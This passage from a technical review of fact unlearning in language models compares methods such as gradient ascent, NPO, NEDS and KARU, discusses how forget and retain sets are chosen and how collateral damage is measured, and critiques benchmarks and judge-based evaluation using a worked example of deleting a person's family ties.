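where $F$ is how closely the model's answers about the deleted contract still match the correct ones, and $K$ is the same for the contracts it should keep. Both range from 0 to 1, and a perfect deletion scores 0. The table shows the score for the contract between A and B, followed by the score for the one between A and C.

| Method | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
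|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 54.4 / 33.1 | 35.8 / 21.4 | 57.6 / 50.9 |
| Gradient ascent, retain term | 65.6 / 29.4 | 36.0 / 26.4 | 35.5 / 32.7 |
| Gradient ascent, penalty for changed answers | 70.3 / 54.6 | 66.8 / 74.0 | 73.5 / 60.3 |
| Training towards "I don't know" | 31.6 / 25.1 | 19.3 / 11.5 | 28.9 / 26.3 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 39.8 / 37.8 | 36.1 / 31.5 | 39.4 / 38.4 |

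The better-connected contract was harder to remove in 14 of the 15 comparisons, probably because deleting it can disturb more of the knowledge the model has to keep. That knowledge includes 13 other contracts that name A or B but only seven that name A or C. Connectivity mattered most for gradient ascent and little for negative preference optimisation.

Qiu and colleagues also compared three groups of ten companies with 9, 21 and 45 contracts. Gradient ascent on Llama scored 43.0, 46.9 and 57.6, so deletion became harder as the graph became denser. Training towards "I don't know" scored about the same in all three. The published results for negative preference optimisation on Llama are identical to three decimal places in the sparsest and densest groups, including the error margins, which looks like a copying error.

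Connectivity is hard to separate from frequency here. A company in the densest group appears in nine contracts, and one in the sparsest group appears in at most two, so the model has also seen the names of companies in the densest group more often. When Qiu and colleagues added relationships between some of TOFU's invented authors without changing the number of questions about each, connectivity made little difference. With gradient ascent, the gap in deviation score between well-connected and poorly connected authors rose only from about 3 to about 6.

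They also put the names Goldman Sachs and William Shakespeare into invented contracts and report that Goldman Sachs, which has more web search results, was harder to remove in 12 of 15 comparisons. Because the contracts were invented, the test gives little evidence about removing what a model learned about either name in its original training.

If facts about well-connected entities are harder to unlearn, the number of facts in a joint cut underestimates the training needed to remove them. Ron has many more connections than Ginny or George, so removing his ties to his parents may take more training than removing theirs. A developer could give such facts a higher weight when choosing the cut, but nobody knows how much higher it should be.

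Unlearning can also do more damage to facts of the same type as the target. After gradient ascent removed one sales contract from Llama, the match was 0.772 on a sales contract between unrelated companies and 0.955 on an unrelated employment contract. When the deleted contract was for employment, the match was 0.950 for sales and 0.744 for employment. Unlearning a long list of family ties is therefore likely to damage the model's knowledge of other families, however well the developer chooses the cut.

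### Facts learned in the same passage

A knowledge graph stores facts as separate triples, but the model may have learned several of them together. For example, one sentence in a biography may give a man's job, wife and children, and a deletion request may cover only the children. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) studied such cases with new versions of EDU-RELAT and TOFU in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*. They trained models on the same facts in different forms, then used gradient ascent or task vectors to remove some of them. The forget examples described each fact separately, in wording that the model had not seen.

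Each model's score reflects how much retained knowledge it lost as it forgot the targets. A score of 0.5 means it lost the targets and the retained knowledge at about the same rate, so the method could not remove the targets selectively. When every training text contained one fact, scores were generally around 0.6 or higher. When the training passages mixed targets with facts to keep, scores were close to 0.5 except for gradient ascent with Llama-2-7B on TOFU.

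Deletion was easier when the targets made up whole passages, so that no passage contained both targets and facts to keep. Writing each fact as a separate sentence also made it easier. The researchers suspect that intertwined wording ties the facts together in training, and they cite earlier evidence that a model can store everything in a biography with the person's name.

A list of targets may therefore be easier to remove if it covers every fact in certain passages. When two cuts are otherwise about equally good, a developer with the training text could choose the one whose facts appear alongside other targets or on their own. Adding harmless facts just to complete a passage would be hard to justify, because the model would lose them only to make the targets easier to remove.

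Targets that the model had learned in three wordings were harder to remove than targets it had learned in one. But the balance between forgetting and retention improved when the model had learned three wordings of the facts to be kept, and also when it had learned three wordings of every fact. A company that trains a model on its own records could therefore make later deletions easier by including several wordings of every record and keeping separate facts in separate sentences.

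These experiments, like those with PISTOL, use facts that the researchers added to a model after its original training. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, argues that such facts are more isolated than those learned in the original training. Success in removing added facts may therefore not carry over to facts the model learned originally.

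### Popular and rare facts on one list

Even unconnected targets may need different amounts of training. *Anatomy of Unlearning* (Borisiuk, Savchenko et al., 2026) built a benchmark, DUET, from 28,600 Wikidata facts that Llama-3.1-8B already knew. The paper measured a fact's popularity by how many Wikipedia links its subject and object had, and unlearned either the most popular or the rarest 5% of DUET's facts about cities. It did this with both the original model and a copy first trained on all the facts in DUET. The table shows how often another model judged the answers correct before and after gradient ascent.

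| Model | Facts removed | Accuracy on removed facts | Accuracy on retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Rare | 0.584 → 0.368 | 0.839 → 0.670 |
| Original | Popular | 0.915 → 0.804 | 0.839 → 0.752 |
| Trained on the facts first | Rare | 0.773 → 0.507 | 0.862 → 0.842 |
| Trained on the facts first | Popular | 0.862 → 0.261 | 0.862 → 0.555 |

In the original model, the same training lowered accuracy about twice as much on rare facts as on popular ones. The wording of the model's answers about popular facts came closer to the reference answers, raising the similarity score from 0.766 to 0.918. Borisiuk and colleagues interpret this as an improvement, but the drop in judged accuracy suggests that the model mostly changed how it phrased its answers.

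They recommend training the model on the facts first, because unlearning then proceeds more smoothly. For popular facts, this lowered accuracy to 0.261, compared with 0.804 for direct unlearning, although the model also lost more of what it should have kept. For rare facts, the result was worse than direct unlearning. The extra training raised accuracy from 0.584 to 0.773, and unlearning then lowered it only to 0.507, compared with 0.368 for direct unlearning. Facts about most private individuals are rare in this sense, so a company that followed this advice for Camila could leave the model answering questions about her more accurately than if it had unlearned the fact directly.

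The researchers removed popular and rare facts in separate runs, but a real list may contain both. If training stops once the rare facts are gone, the popular ones may remain, and if it continues, it may do needless damage. Negative preference optimisation partly avoids this because it slows the training on each example separately as that example is unlearned. An average over the list can still hide a few facts that remain in the model, so the developer should check each fact.

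### One training run or several

Requests also arrive at different times. A company can collect them and remove all the requested facts together, or handle each batch of requests as it comes. Later training, even on an unrelated topic, could bring back facts that an earlier run removed.

Peleg and colleagues compared the two approaches on four topics with 25 facts each: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship. They introduced JensUn++, a method that trains the model to reply that it cannot verify the information. They counted a fact as forgotten only if the model never revealed it when asked about it in many different wordings.

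Removing the four topics one after another with JensUn++ left at most about 3% of the facts recoverable on average across three models, and scores on retained questions fell by one to three percentage points. Removing all four at once was slightly less thorough, leaving between 0% and 10% of the facts, but it preserved retained scores slightly better, with changes ranging from a drop of 1.8 points to a gain of 0.6. The choice of training method mattered much more. In the sequential test on Llama-3.2-3B, 29% of the facts remained after negative preference optimisation and 38% after gradient ascent with a retain term.

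With JensUn++ on that model, none of the facts from the first three topics had come back after the fourth run, but 12% of the facts from the fourth topic, the conservatorship, remained. Later runs may have reinforced the earlier ones, because each run trains the model to give the same refusal, or the last topic may have been harder to unlearn. Peleg and colleagues report only one order of topics, so the result fits both explanations.

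Their four topics have little to do with one another, so this comparison leaves out the main advantage of joint deletion, which is that connected targets can share a cut. Suppose the company has already deleted Ron's ties to his parents, a cut of 1.85, and is then asked to remove the fact that George and Ginny are siblings. George and Ginny are still linked through Arthur and Molly, so the company must also delete Ginny's ties to them, which adds 1.5 for a total of 3.35. If all three requests had come together, the smallest cut would have been the parents' ties to Ginny and George, at 3.1, and the model would still be able to name Ron's parents.

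A company that deletes facts in batches should also keep a record of every fact it has removed, including the supporting facts. Otherwise the retain set for a later batch may include a removed fact, and the model could relearn it in the next training run.

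## Protecting the facts around the targets

Once the forget set is complete, the developer has to fill the retain set. Training on the forget set also weakens the model's recall of facts outside it, most strongly those close to the targets. In the Flores request, these are other facts about Camila and Wyatt, and other family ties. A retain set sampled at random from all the facts stored in the model would contain few of them.

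### Why the damage gathers near the targets

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, work out the effect for linear regression, the simplest model that shows it. Each example is a list of numbers, the feature vector $x$, and the model predicts $x^\top\theta$, where $\theta$ holds the parameters. Suppose someone fits the model to $n$ examples whose answers contain random noise with variance $\sigma^2$, then runs $T$ steps of gradient ascent to make it forget one example, $x_f$. Every step moves the parameters along $x_f$. The prediction for another example, $x_q$, therefore shifts in proportion to the inner product $\langle x_q,x_f\rangle$, which is zero when the vectors are at right angles and large when they point the same way.

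The standard of comparison is a model retrained without $x_f$. On an example that should have stayed intact, the expected squared error after gradient ascent exceeds the retrained model's by

$$\langle x_q,x_f\rangle^2\,c\,\sigma^2+O_p(1/n),\qquad c=\left(\frac{(1+2\eta\lVert x_f\rVert^2)^T-1}{\lVert x_f\rVert^2}\right)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and the last term shrinks as the data grow. In words, the extra error is the squared overlap between the two examples, multiplied by a factor that is the same for every retained example. If all the vectors have length 1, an example with an overlap of 0.8 suffers sixteen times as much extra error as one with an overlap of 0.2. The shared factor $c$ depends on how long the training lasts. With a step size of 0.05, it is about 2.5 after 10 steps and 33 after 20, so doubling the training does about 13 times the damage.

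In a language model, which is not linear, the overlap that matters is between the gradients of two facts, and these gradients change during training. For a single small step, though, the loss on a retained fact also rises in proportion to the inner product of the two gradients. *Confess What You Know* used this relation to explain the harm done by unknown facts.

The obvious remedy is to train on retained examples at the same time. Dolgova and Stich analysed this for a simple two-class model that unlearns by training on random labels instead of by gradient ascent. Training on every retained example made the model's predictions for those examples match the retrained model's, but its predictions for unseen examples near the forgotten ones could still be wrong. If language models behave the same way, training on the fact that Camila is a nurse will do little to protect a fact about her that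 the retain set omits.

Their experiments used image classifiers. In one, they removed half of the training pictures of couches from a classifier with 100 classes. After gradient ascent, accuracy on new pictures from all classes was 69.6%, close to the retrained model's 72.1%. On new pictures of couches, it was 31.0%, compared with 49.6% for the retrained model. The average over all classes hid most of this damage. The size of the effect varies by method. With random labels, accuracy on new pictures of couches was 50.2%, no worse than after retraining.

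### How far the damage reaches in language models

Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measured how far the effects of unlearning spread in models that had unlearned a whole field. They took the biology questions from WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge, and had a language model name the topic of each, which gave 584 seed topics. For each topic, they ranked the 1,000 Wikipedia articles closest to it in meaning and generated five multiple-choice questions per article, for a total of 352,961 distinct questions. For the influenza B virus, the first ten articles include influenza A, while those ranked beyond 500 include a database program. When crowd workers compared two articles, they mostly agreed with the ranking if one was among the closest and the other was far away, but did no better than chance if both were far.

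The researchers then tested eight published copies of Llama-3-8B, each of which had unlearned the field by a different method. All eight lost more accuracy near the seed topics than further away. With ELM, which trains the model to answer as if it had no knowledge of the field, accuracy recovered smoothly with distance. With gradient ascent plus a retain term, accuracy stayed well below the original model's at every distance, so a retain term does not by itself keep the damage local. ELM gave nearly the same curve on three other model families, and Rinberg and colleagues conclude that the pattern depends more on the method than on the model, although they tried only ELM on all four families.

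The true decline with distance is probably steeper than measured. Each model had unlearned the whole field, so an article far from one seed topic could be close to another. The comparison between methods has a different weakness, because 82% of the correct answers are B or C. A model too damaged to answer the questions would score 44% if it always chose C but 8% if it always chose D.

Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PREUNLEARN*, varied the forget set as well as the method. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subjects by meaning, drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each subject, and unlearned each of the 100 sets separately. With gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity rose 5.20-fold on the forget set, 3.80-fold on other passages about the same subject, and 2.42-fold on passages about the other nine subjects. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the passages fell by 9.3, 3.6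 and 2.9 percentage points respectively, so the drop was only slightly larger for the same subject than for the other nine.

Gradient ascent did far more damage than negative preference optimisation (NPO). On Qwen2.5-7B, it raised perplexity on the forget set 12.85-fold. NPO and a third method, UNDIAL, raised it by a factor of between 1.05 and 1.65 on the two models, and by less elsewhere. But a method that hardly affects the targets has little chance to harm anything else. Su and colleagues therefore also define a damage ratio, which divides the harm to a set of other passages, $e$, by the harm to the forget set, $f$:

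$$\rho=\frac{\log(\text{perplexity}_e^{\text{after}}/\text{perplexity}_e^{\text{before}})}{\log(\text{perplexity}_f^{\text{after}}/\text{perplexity}_f^{\text{before}})}.$$

A ratio of 0 means the damage stayed within the forget set, and a ratio of 1 means other passages were damaged as much as the targets. The average rises for gradient ascent on Llama correspond to ratios of about 0.81 for passages on the same subject and 0.54 for unrelated passages, so even unrelated passages were damaged more than half as much as the targets.

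The choice of forget set also affected the amount of damage under identical training. Su and colleagues report that, for gradient ascent on Llama, the most damaging set did 2.15 times as much damage as the least damaging one. This figure may be a mistake, because they also give it as the ratio between the nearest and farthest layers, where it does follow from 5.20 and 2.42.

### Predicting the damage before training

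Before training on a forget set, a developer would like to know how much harm it will do. Su and colleagues trained simple regression models to predict $\rho$ from 80 features of the forget set and of the passages at risk, such as length, vocabulary and variety. Computing these features requires only the texts and their embeddings. The most informative feature was the distance between the average embeddings of the two sets, with more damage when they were closer.

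On a subject held back from the training data, the best of three regression models explained between 58% and 89% of the variation in $\rho$, depending on the language model and the unlearning method. For gradient ascent on Qwen, the three models explained 26%, 50% and 75%, and in practice nobody would know in advance which one to trust. It is also unclear how well the predictor ranks sets by risk, because Su and colleagues report a rank correlation for UNDIAL on Llama of at least 0.86 in one place and 0.59 in another.

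The predictor learns from earlier unlearning runs (90 here) and must be trained separately for each combination of model and method, so it only makes sense for a company that unlearns often. Such a company might use it to choose between two cuts of similar weight, such as deleting Camila's marriage or the tie between Wyatt and his father. But those two forget sets are far more alike than two encyclopaedia subjects are, and the experiment does not test whether the predictor can distinguish between such similar sets.

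### Holding the neighbours in place

The benchmark *GONE* comes with an unlearning method, NEDS (Neighborhood-Expanded Distribution Shaping), that protects the facts nearest to each target. It sorts facts into three groups: the targets, which the model is trained to forget; their "correlated neighbours", which it is trained to keep; and more distant facts, which are used to test what else it has lost.

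NEDS uses ten neighbours per target. It looks for entities close to the target's subject, either in meaning or through their links in the graph, and takes facts about those entities. A distant fact has the same subject as the target, but its object must lie more than three steps from the target's object in the graph, and its relation must come from a different family. If the target is a person's birthplace, the person's profession can serve as a distant fact, but their nationality cannot.

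For one target, the training loss is

$$\log(1+r^{\beta})+\lambda\sum_{n=1}^{10}w_n\left[-\log\pi_\theta(y_n|x_n)\right].$$

The first term is the NPO loss without its constant factor of $2/\beta$, and $r is again the answer's current probability divided by its original one. The second term is the ordinary training loss on the ten neighbours, each weighted by $w_n$, with an overall strength $\lambda$. When a change that weakens the target would also weaken a neighbour, the second term counteracts the effect on the neighbour, ideally leaving only the part of the change that affects the target alone.

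The table shows results for Mistral-7B. The three forgetting scores are one minus the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones, so a higher score means more forgetting. The last column shows the overlap itself on the distant facts.

| Method | Target, asked directly | Target, asked in reverse | Chain questions | Distant facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.253 | 0.364 | 0.582 | 0.653 |
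| Gradient ascent | 0.985 | 0.322 | 0.778 | 0.834 |
| NPO | 0.992 | 0.730 | 0.998 | 0.717 |
| NEDS | 1.000 | 0.562 | 0.999 | 0.839 |

NEDS kept more of the distant facts than NPO, but gradient ascent, which doesn't protect any facts, kept almost as many as NEDS. All three methods scored higher on these facts than the original model. Unlearning is unlikely to have taught the model more about them, so the higher scores probably come from a change in how it phrases its answers. On Llama-3-8B, NPO scored higher than NEDS on the distant facts (0.938 against 0.698), but it had forgotten much less, scoring 0.635 on the direct questions where NEDS scored 1.000.

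None of these scores covers the ten neighbours that NEDS trains the model to keep. RWKU, the benchmark about famous people, does include questions about neighbouring facts. Accuracy on those questions fell from 90.7% to 57.7% with NEDS, but only to 86.7% with NPO. NEDS also lowered accuracy on the targets more, from 79.6% to 50.9%, compared with 69.7% for NPO. The researchers say accuracy on neighbouring facts fell because those facts are too entangled with the targets. But their retain examples for RWKU came from tests of general ability, so the model may never have trained on those neighbours.

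In another experiment, they replaced 80% of the chosen neighbours with random entities. The score on distant facts only rose from 0.882 to 0.894. They see this as a sign that NEDS tolerates bad neighbours, but it could equally mean that the choice of neighbours has little effect on distant facts. The models in this experiment had also barely forgotten their targets, with direct scores below 0.09, so there was little damage to prevent.

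A fact's distance from the targets in the graph is an imperfect guide to its risk of damage from unlearning. After NEDS, the model gave the correct answers an average probability of 0.85 for the quarter of distant facts whose internal representations were least similar to the targets', and 0.75 for the most similar quarter. The researchers do not report the same comparison before unlearning, so part of the gap may have been there already.

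### Practising the nearest examples more often

*What Should LLMs Forget* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026; not the group behind the survey) presents KARU, an unlearning method that measures closeness inside the model instead. KARU uses reinforcement learning. When the model answers questions about the facts to be forgotten, KARU penalizes words that reveal those facts and rewards words that express a refusal. On retain questions, it reverses the rewards and penalties.

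KARU also practises some retain examples more than others. It ranks them by the distance between their internal representations and the average of the forget set. This distance (the Mahalanobis distance) counts for less in directions in which the forget examples themselves vary widely. If $k$ is an example's rank and $m$ is the number of examples that count as nearby, the chance of drawing the example is proportional to

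$$1+b\cdot\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{k}{m}\right),$$

where $b$ sets the strength. With $b=3$ and $m=100$, the model sees the closest example about four times as often as a distant one, and the fiftieth closest two and a half times as often. Xu and colleagues treated the closest 10% or 15% as nearby. The ranking barely changed during training, so a developer needs to compute it only once.

They tested this sampling on Llama-3-8B with RWKU and two reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO. The scores measure overlap with the correct answers on a scale from 0 to 100.

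| Algorithm and sampling | Targets, all questions | Targets, direct questions | Targets, adversarial prompts | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, uniform | 24.0 | 17.7 | 26.8 | 61.6 |
| PPO, nearest more often | 23.7 | 13.5 | 32.5 | 67.7 |
| GRPO, uniform | 22.1 | 14.0 | 31.5 | 65.3 |
| GRPO, nearest more often | 22.6 | 11.2 | 34.0 | 71.1 |

The model scored about six points higher on the neighbouring facts, and its overall score on the targets hardly changed. This is better evidence for protecting neighbours than the NEDS results, because it measures the neighbours directly. The score on the neighbours was still well below the original model's 87.6.

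With both algorithms, however, the model revealed less when asked directly but more when given prompts designed to extract the fact, a shift the overall score does not show. Xu and colleagues give no error margins, so the shift may be due to chance. It would also be expected if some of the protected facts lead back to the target, and KARU does not check whether they do.

### Delete, protect or leave alone

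NEDS and KARU protect the facts closest to a target, but other methods choose facts to delete from this same group. DUMIC cuts paths that run through these facts, and GraphSU gives its largest forgetting weights to the nearest examples. NEDS therefore carries the same risk as MAGE's neighbour set. For the Flores target, it could preserve the supporting fact "Xavier's child is Wyatt".

NEDS tries to remove one fact and disturb nothing else, so it does not aim at deep unlearning. *GONE* includes chain questions, but they do not test whether someone can still infer the target. For example, after the model has unlearned who directed a film, a chain question may ask which country the director comes from. That answer follows from the target, and a model that gets it wrong may still hold facts that identify the director.

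Protecting neighbours may keep such chains usable. When the researchers replaced 80% of the neighbours with random entities, the forgetting score on chain questions rose from 0.223 to 0.355. Replacing 30% or 50% did not raise it, so the evidence is weak.

A fact's closeness to the target does not show whether it reveals the target, so a developer can use support to choose which facts to delete, and use closeness only to decide which of the remaining facts need protection.

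Suppose that the company protects the Flores target by deleting Camila's marriage. It could then sort the facts nearby as follows.

| Fact | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Camila's husband is Xavier | Delete | It is part of the cut |
| Wyatt's father is Xavier | Leave out of both sets | It supports the target, but the cut already breaks the path |
| Camila is a nurse | Protect | It is close to the target and does not reveal it |
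| Reid Perry's father is Richard Perry | Protect | It concerns another family, but unlearning family ties tends to damage others |
| Paris is the capital of France | Leave out of both sets | It is unlikely to suffer much |

The fact about Wyatt's father is the hard case. Protecting it is harmless if training fully removes the marriage, but if some trace of the marriage survives, protecting it preserves the other half of the path. Leaving the fact out of both sets is a compromise, though the model may lose it as a side effect of unlearning. The company could wait until tests confirm that the model no longer reveals the marriage under any wording, then train briefly on the father fact and test again.

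A simpler policy is to exclude a fact from the retain set whenever a short path links its object to the target's object, as *GONE* does with its distant facts. This avoids having to judge which paths support the target, but it leaves many of the most exposed facts unprotected. Sorting those facts one by one takes more work, but the retain set should include as many as possible of those that are safe to retain, because protection may not extend to facts it omits.

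### A fact in both sets

Mistakes in this sorting can put the same fact in both sets. Suppose that the marriage is in the forget set as part of the cut, and also in the retain set because someone sampled it as a fact about Xavier. Let $p$ be the probability of the correct answer, and let $\lambda_F$ and $\lambda_R$ now be the weights that this one fact carries in the two terms. With gradient ascent, its total loss is

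$$\lambda_F\log p-\lambda_R\log p=(\lambda_F-\lambda_R)\log p.$$

If the weights are equal, the terms cancel and training on the fact has no effect. Otherwise, the probability keeps moving in the direction set by the term with the larger weight.

NPO can instead settle at a point in between, because its push against the answer weakens as $r$ falls, while the retain term's push does not. The two balance when

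$$\lambda_F\,\frac{2r^\beta}{1+r^\beta}=\lambda_R.$$

With equal weights, this happens at $r=1$, so the answer keeps its original probability. If the forget term has twice the weight, it happens at $r^\beta=1/3$. The answer then keeps a third of its original probability with $\beta=1$, but only about one part in 59,000 with $\beta=0.1$. The effect of a clerical error can therefore depend on a setting that the developer chose for other reasons.

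The NEDS loss lacks the factor of $2/\beta$, which favours the retain side. With the researchers' $\beta$ of 0.1, the push against the answer starts at only 0.05. A neighbour weight $\lambda w_n$ above 0.05 would outweigh that push and make the model more likely to give the answer than before. These calculations treat the fact on its own, but in real training every other example also affects it.

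A fact that appears in both the forget set and the retain set is harder to notice when the two sets word it differently. The forget set might ask who Camila's husband is, and the retain set who Xavier's wife is. These examples train different answers, so their effects may not cancel out. The model may stop naming Xavier as Camila's husband but still name Camila as Xavier's wife, and a test that repeats the forget question would miss this. Before training, the developer should compare the two sets as triples, with aliases merged and inverses added, because a search for matching sentences would miss the overlap.

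## Testing whether the facts are gone

After training a model on the forget set, the developer has to check whether anyone can still get the target fact from it and what else it has lost. *How Well Do LLMs Unlearn Facts?* (Dahal and Xiong) illustrates some of the tests with the fact that Einstein won a Nobel Prize. A tester first asks which prize Einstein won, then rewords the question, then asks for the fact by way of a related one ("Which physicist who developed relativity won a Nobel Prize?"). The model should still identify Einstein as a physicist.

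Deep unlearning also requires testing whether the remaining facts imply the target. Suppose the company has deleted the facts that Wyatt is Camila's child and that she married Xavier. It could then run six tests in this order.

| Test | Example | What a bad result means |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Who is Camila's child? | Training did not remove the target |
| Rewordings | Whose son is Wyatt? | The model lost one wording of the fact and kept another |
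| Question through a related fact | Which school does Camila's child attend? | The model can still use the target |
| Inference from the remaining facts | Do the facts the model still gives imply that Wyatt is Camila's child? | A supporting path is still open |
| Nearby facts | What is Camila's job? | The training caused collateral forgetting |
| General ability | Tests of reasoning and general knowledge | The training damaged the whole model |

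The first three tests take few resources to run, and a target that fails any of them needs more work regardless of its results on the later tests. The company should also run these three on the marriage fact, because the cut protects the target only if training removed the facts in the cut.

Good results on the first four tests mean little without good results on the last two, since a ruined model also fails to give the target. Testing general ability can't replace testing nearby facts. In one run by Wei and colleagues, gradient ascent with a retain term left only 17.5% of Llama-3-8B's answers about nearby facts unchanged, but its score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, fell only from 0.633 to 0.627.

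### Asking a judge what the remaining facts imply

For the fourth test, Wei and colleagues search the unlearned model again for facts that connect the target's subject to its object. They give these facts to a judge, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, along with each fact's entropy, which measures the unlearned model's uncertainty. The judge must treat the facts as true, use no outside knowledge, and rate how well they support the target.

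| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The facts have no logical connection to the target |
| 1 | Very weak support |
| 2 | Some connection, but uncertain or incomplete |
| 3 | A reasonable path, with some uncertainty |
| 4 | A sound path that the model holds fairly firmly |
| 5 | The target itself or a close equivalent, held firmly, or several strong paths |

A rating of 3 or more means that someone could reasonably infer the target. In one example from the judge's instructions, the target is that Einstein lived in the United States. The facts are that he worked at Princeton University, Princeton is in New Jersey, and New Jersey is part of the United States. These facts are rated 3 because the model is unsure of the first one and people usually, but not always, live in the country where they work.

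Let $f(G_t,t)$ be the judge's rating for target $t$ given the supporting subgraph $G_t$ from before unlearning, and let $G'_t$ be the subgraph found afterwards. The effectiveness score is the average relative fall in the rating:

$$\text{Effectiveness}=\mathbb{E}_t\left[\frac{f(G_t,t)-f(G'_t,t)}{f(G_t,t)}\right].$$

The researchers also compute a score for which the judge sees only the target and the model's confidence in it. Suppose both ratings for Camila's target start at 5. If the target-only rating falls to 1, effectiveness is 0.8. If the rating falls only to 3 when the judge also sees the marriage and the identity of Wyatt's father, effectiveness is 0.4. Even 0.4 overstates Camila's protection, because a rating of 3 means her target can still be inferred. The share of targets rated below 3 would be easier to interpret than the average fall.

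Wei and colleagues chose 200 targets for each of two models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They trained each model on its targets without supporting facts, using five methods, either full training or LoRA, and two formats for the training examples. In 33 of the 40 combinations, effectiveness was at least 20% lower when the judge was given the whole subgraph than when it was given only the target.

These percentages make the difference look larger than it was. In 23 of the 40 combinations, the score on the target alone was below 0.2, so a small absolute drop became a large relative one. The average drop was about 0.09. So in many combinations, the training had barely removed the target, and hidden supporting paths were a secondary problem.

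One fact targeted for unlearning was that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place, an office complex in Toronto. After unlearning, the entropy of this fact rose from 0.252 to 1.127 bits, above the 1-bit limit for counting a fact as known. But the model retained the facts that B+H Architects is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place. The judge inferred the target from these two facts, though this is only a plausible guess because a property company can employ many architects.

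Other, simpler leaks were restatements of the unlearned fact. After the model unlearned that Alexander Morten played for the football club Wanderers, it still affirmed that he worked there. A developer could have caught this by adding restatements to the forget set, without searching for longer paths.

#### Whether the judge is reliable

To check the judge, the researchers took 50 targets, hid some of the facts at random to vary the strength of the evidence, and had three PhD students rate the same material. They report a strong correlation between the average ratings, though both the judge and the students made errors. In one case, the target itself was among 47 facts in the subgraph, and the judge found it and gave a 5, while the human rating was 0. In the Mooresville case, the judge missed the chain of false links that leads to the right county and gave a 1, while the human rating was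 4.

The researchers also read the judge's reasoning for the 50 targets and found that it used no outside knowledge. Excluding outside knowledge keeps the judge from recognising a famous fact and crediting the model with it. But it also makes the test too lenient, because someone who wants to know who Camila's child is can combine the model's answers with surnames, public records and common sense.

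The result also depends on the entropy limit, which sets how confident the model must be in a fact before it goes to the judge. When Wei and colleagues lowered the limit, low-confidence facts dropped out of the subgraph and measured effectiveness rose, although the model had not changed. A developer should therefore set the limit before training and report it with the score.

### Different scores with the same name

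Several papers on deep unlearning use the words "recall" and "effectiveness" for different quantities.

| Score | What it measures | Better when |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, Wu and colleagues | Largest share of any minimal deletion set that the model has forgotten | High |
| Recall, Wei and colleagues | Share of the original supporting subgraph that the search still finds | Low |
| Effectiveness, Wei and colleagues | Relative fall in a judge's rating of how inferable the target is | High |
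| Effectiveness, Wang and colleagues | Average loss of confidence in the supporting paths | High |

The two kinds of recall can take opposite values for the same model, even when both scores are perfect. In the example of the five facts about the Flores and Ross family, a model that forgets the target and both versions of the marriage has a recall of 1 as Wu and colleagues define it. Its recall is 0 as Wei and colleagues define it, because their search can no longer get from Camila to Xavier and so finds nothing.

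Low recall of the original supporting facts does not guarantee that the target can no longer be inferred, because one surviving path is enough. When Wei and colleagues applied gradient ascent to Llama with full training on sentences, the search afterwards found only 25.7% of the original supporting facts, but effectiveness was just 0.076. This recall also leaves out new links that the model labels as true only after training.

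The two effectiveness scores even share an abbreviation, UES. Wang and colleagues define the confidence of a path as that of its least certain fact, $C(P)=\min_{d\in P}u(d)$. If $C_0(P)$ is this confidence before unlearning and $C_1(P)$ the confidence afterwards, the path's score is

$$s(P)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the model now gets any fact on } P \text{ wrong},\\[4pt] 1-\dfrac{C_1(P)}{C_0(P)} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

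A fact with zero confidence also counts as wrong. Effectiveness is the average of $s(P)$ over each target's paths, and then over the targets. Suppose the confidence of the path from Ron through Arthur to Ginny falls from 0.8 to 0.6, but the model still answers both questions correctly. The path then scores 0.25. If the model answers either question wrongly or chooses "Unknown", the path scores 1.

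Averaging over paths can hide a complete failure. If a target has 20 supporting paths and training breaks 19 of them, effectiveness is 0.95 even if the last path is untouched. A judge who saw that path might rate the target just as easy to infer as before, an effectiveness of 0 on the other scale. The graph Wang and colleagues used to test Qwen3.5-27B had about 32 paths per target, so the cut's average effectiveness of 0.92 could mean that two or three paths remain open for every target.

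Their score also covers only the supporting paths. It would not change if the model still stated the target fact, so it needs to appear next to the result of the direct question.

### When the forget set shapes its own test

A test can favour a method because both rely on the same facts, assumptions or wording. For example, DUMIC's effectiveness score counts a path as broken if the model gives one wrong answer on it, and the developer trains the model to lose at least one fact on every path that the search found. On those paths, the score mostly measures whether the training worked.

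Wang and colleagues reduce the problem by testing on paths from their reference graph instead of the paths that DUMIC found. They also train on sentences but test with multiple-choice questions. The test can therefore detect failures where the search missed a path, or where the model lost a sentence but kept the fact.

The separation is incomplete, though, because they used Gemini 3.1 Pro in both the path search and the preparation of the test data. If the model fails to find some kind of inference, it could be missing from both. The targets were also the facts with the most supporting paths, so the results may not apply to a private person with two or three recorded family ties.

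#### Losses that neither score counts

Local consistency, the other main score, excludes each target's supporting subgraph. This makes sense if the score should cover only knowledge unrelated to the target. But it also means that the facts in the cut, which unlearning deliberately removes, do not count as losses for that target.

The omission also affects the supporting facts that the cut was meant to spare (380 on Qwen). If training damages one of them, local consistency for that target stays the same, and effectiveness may even rise, because another fact on a supporting path is now wrong. Neither score therefore measures how well the minimum cut spares supporting facts, which is the one thing that distinguishes it from deleting the whole subgraph. The developer could measure this by testing the spared facts separately.

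#### Training on the test's own question

The wording of the training examples can also inflate a score. Wei and colleagues trained some models on plain sentences and others on the same Yes, No or Unknown question later used in the search. Average effectiveness was about 0.11 with sentences and 0.38 with questions.

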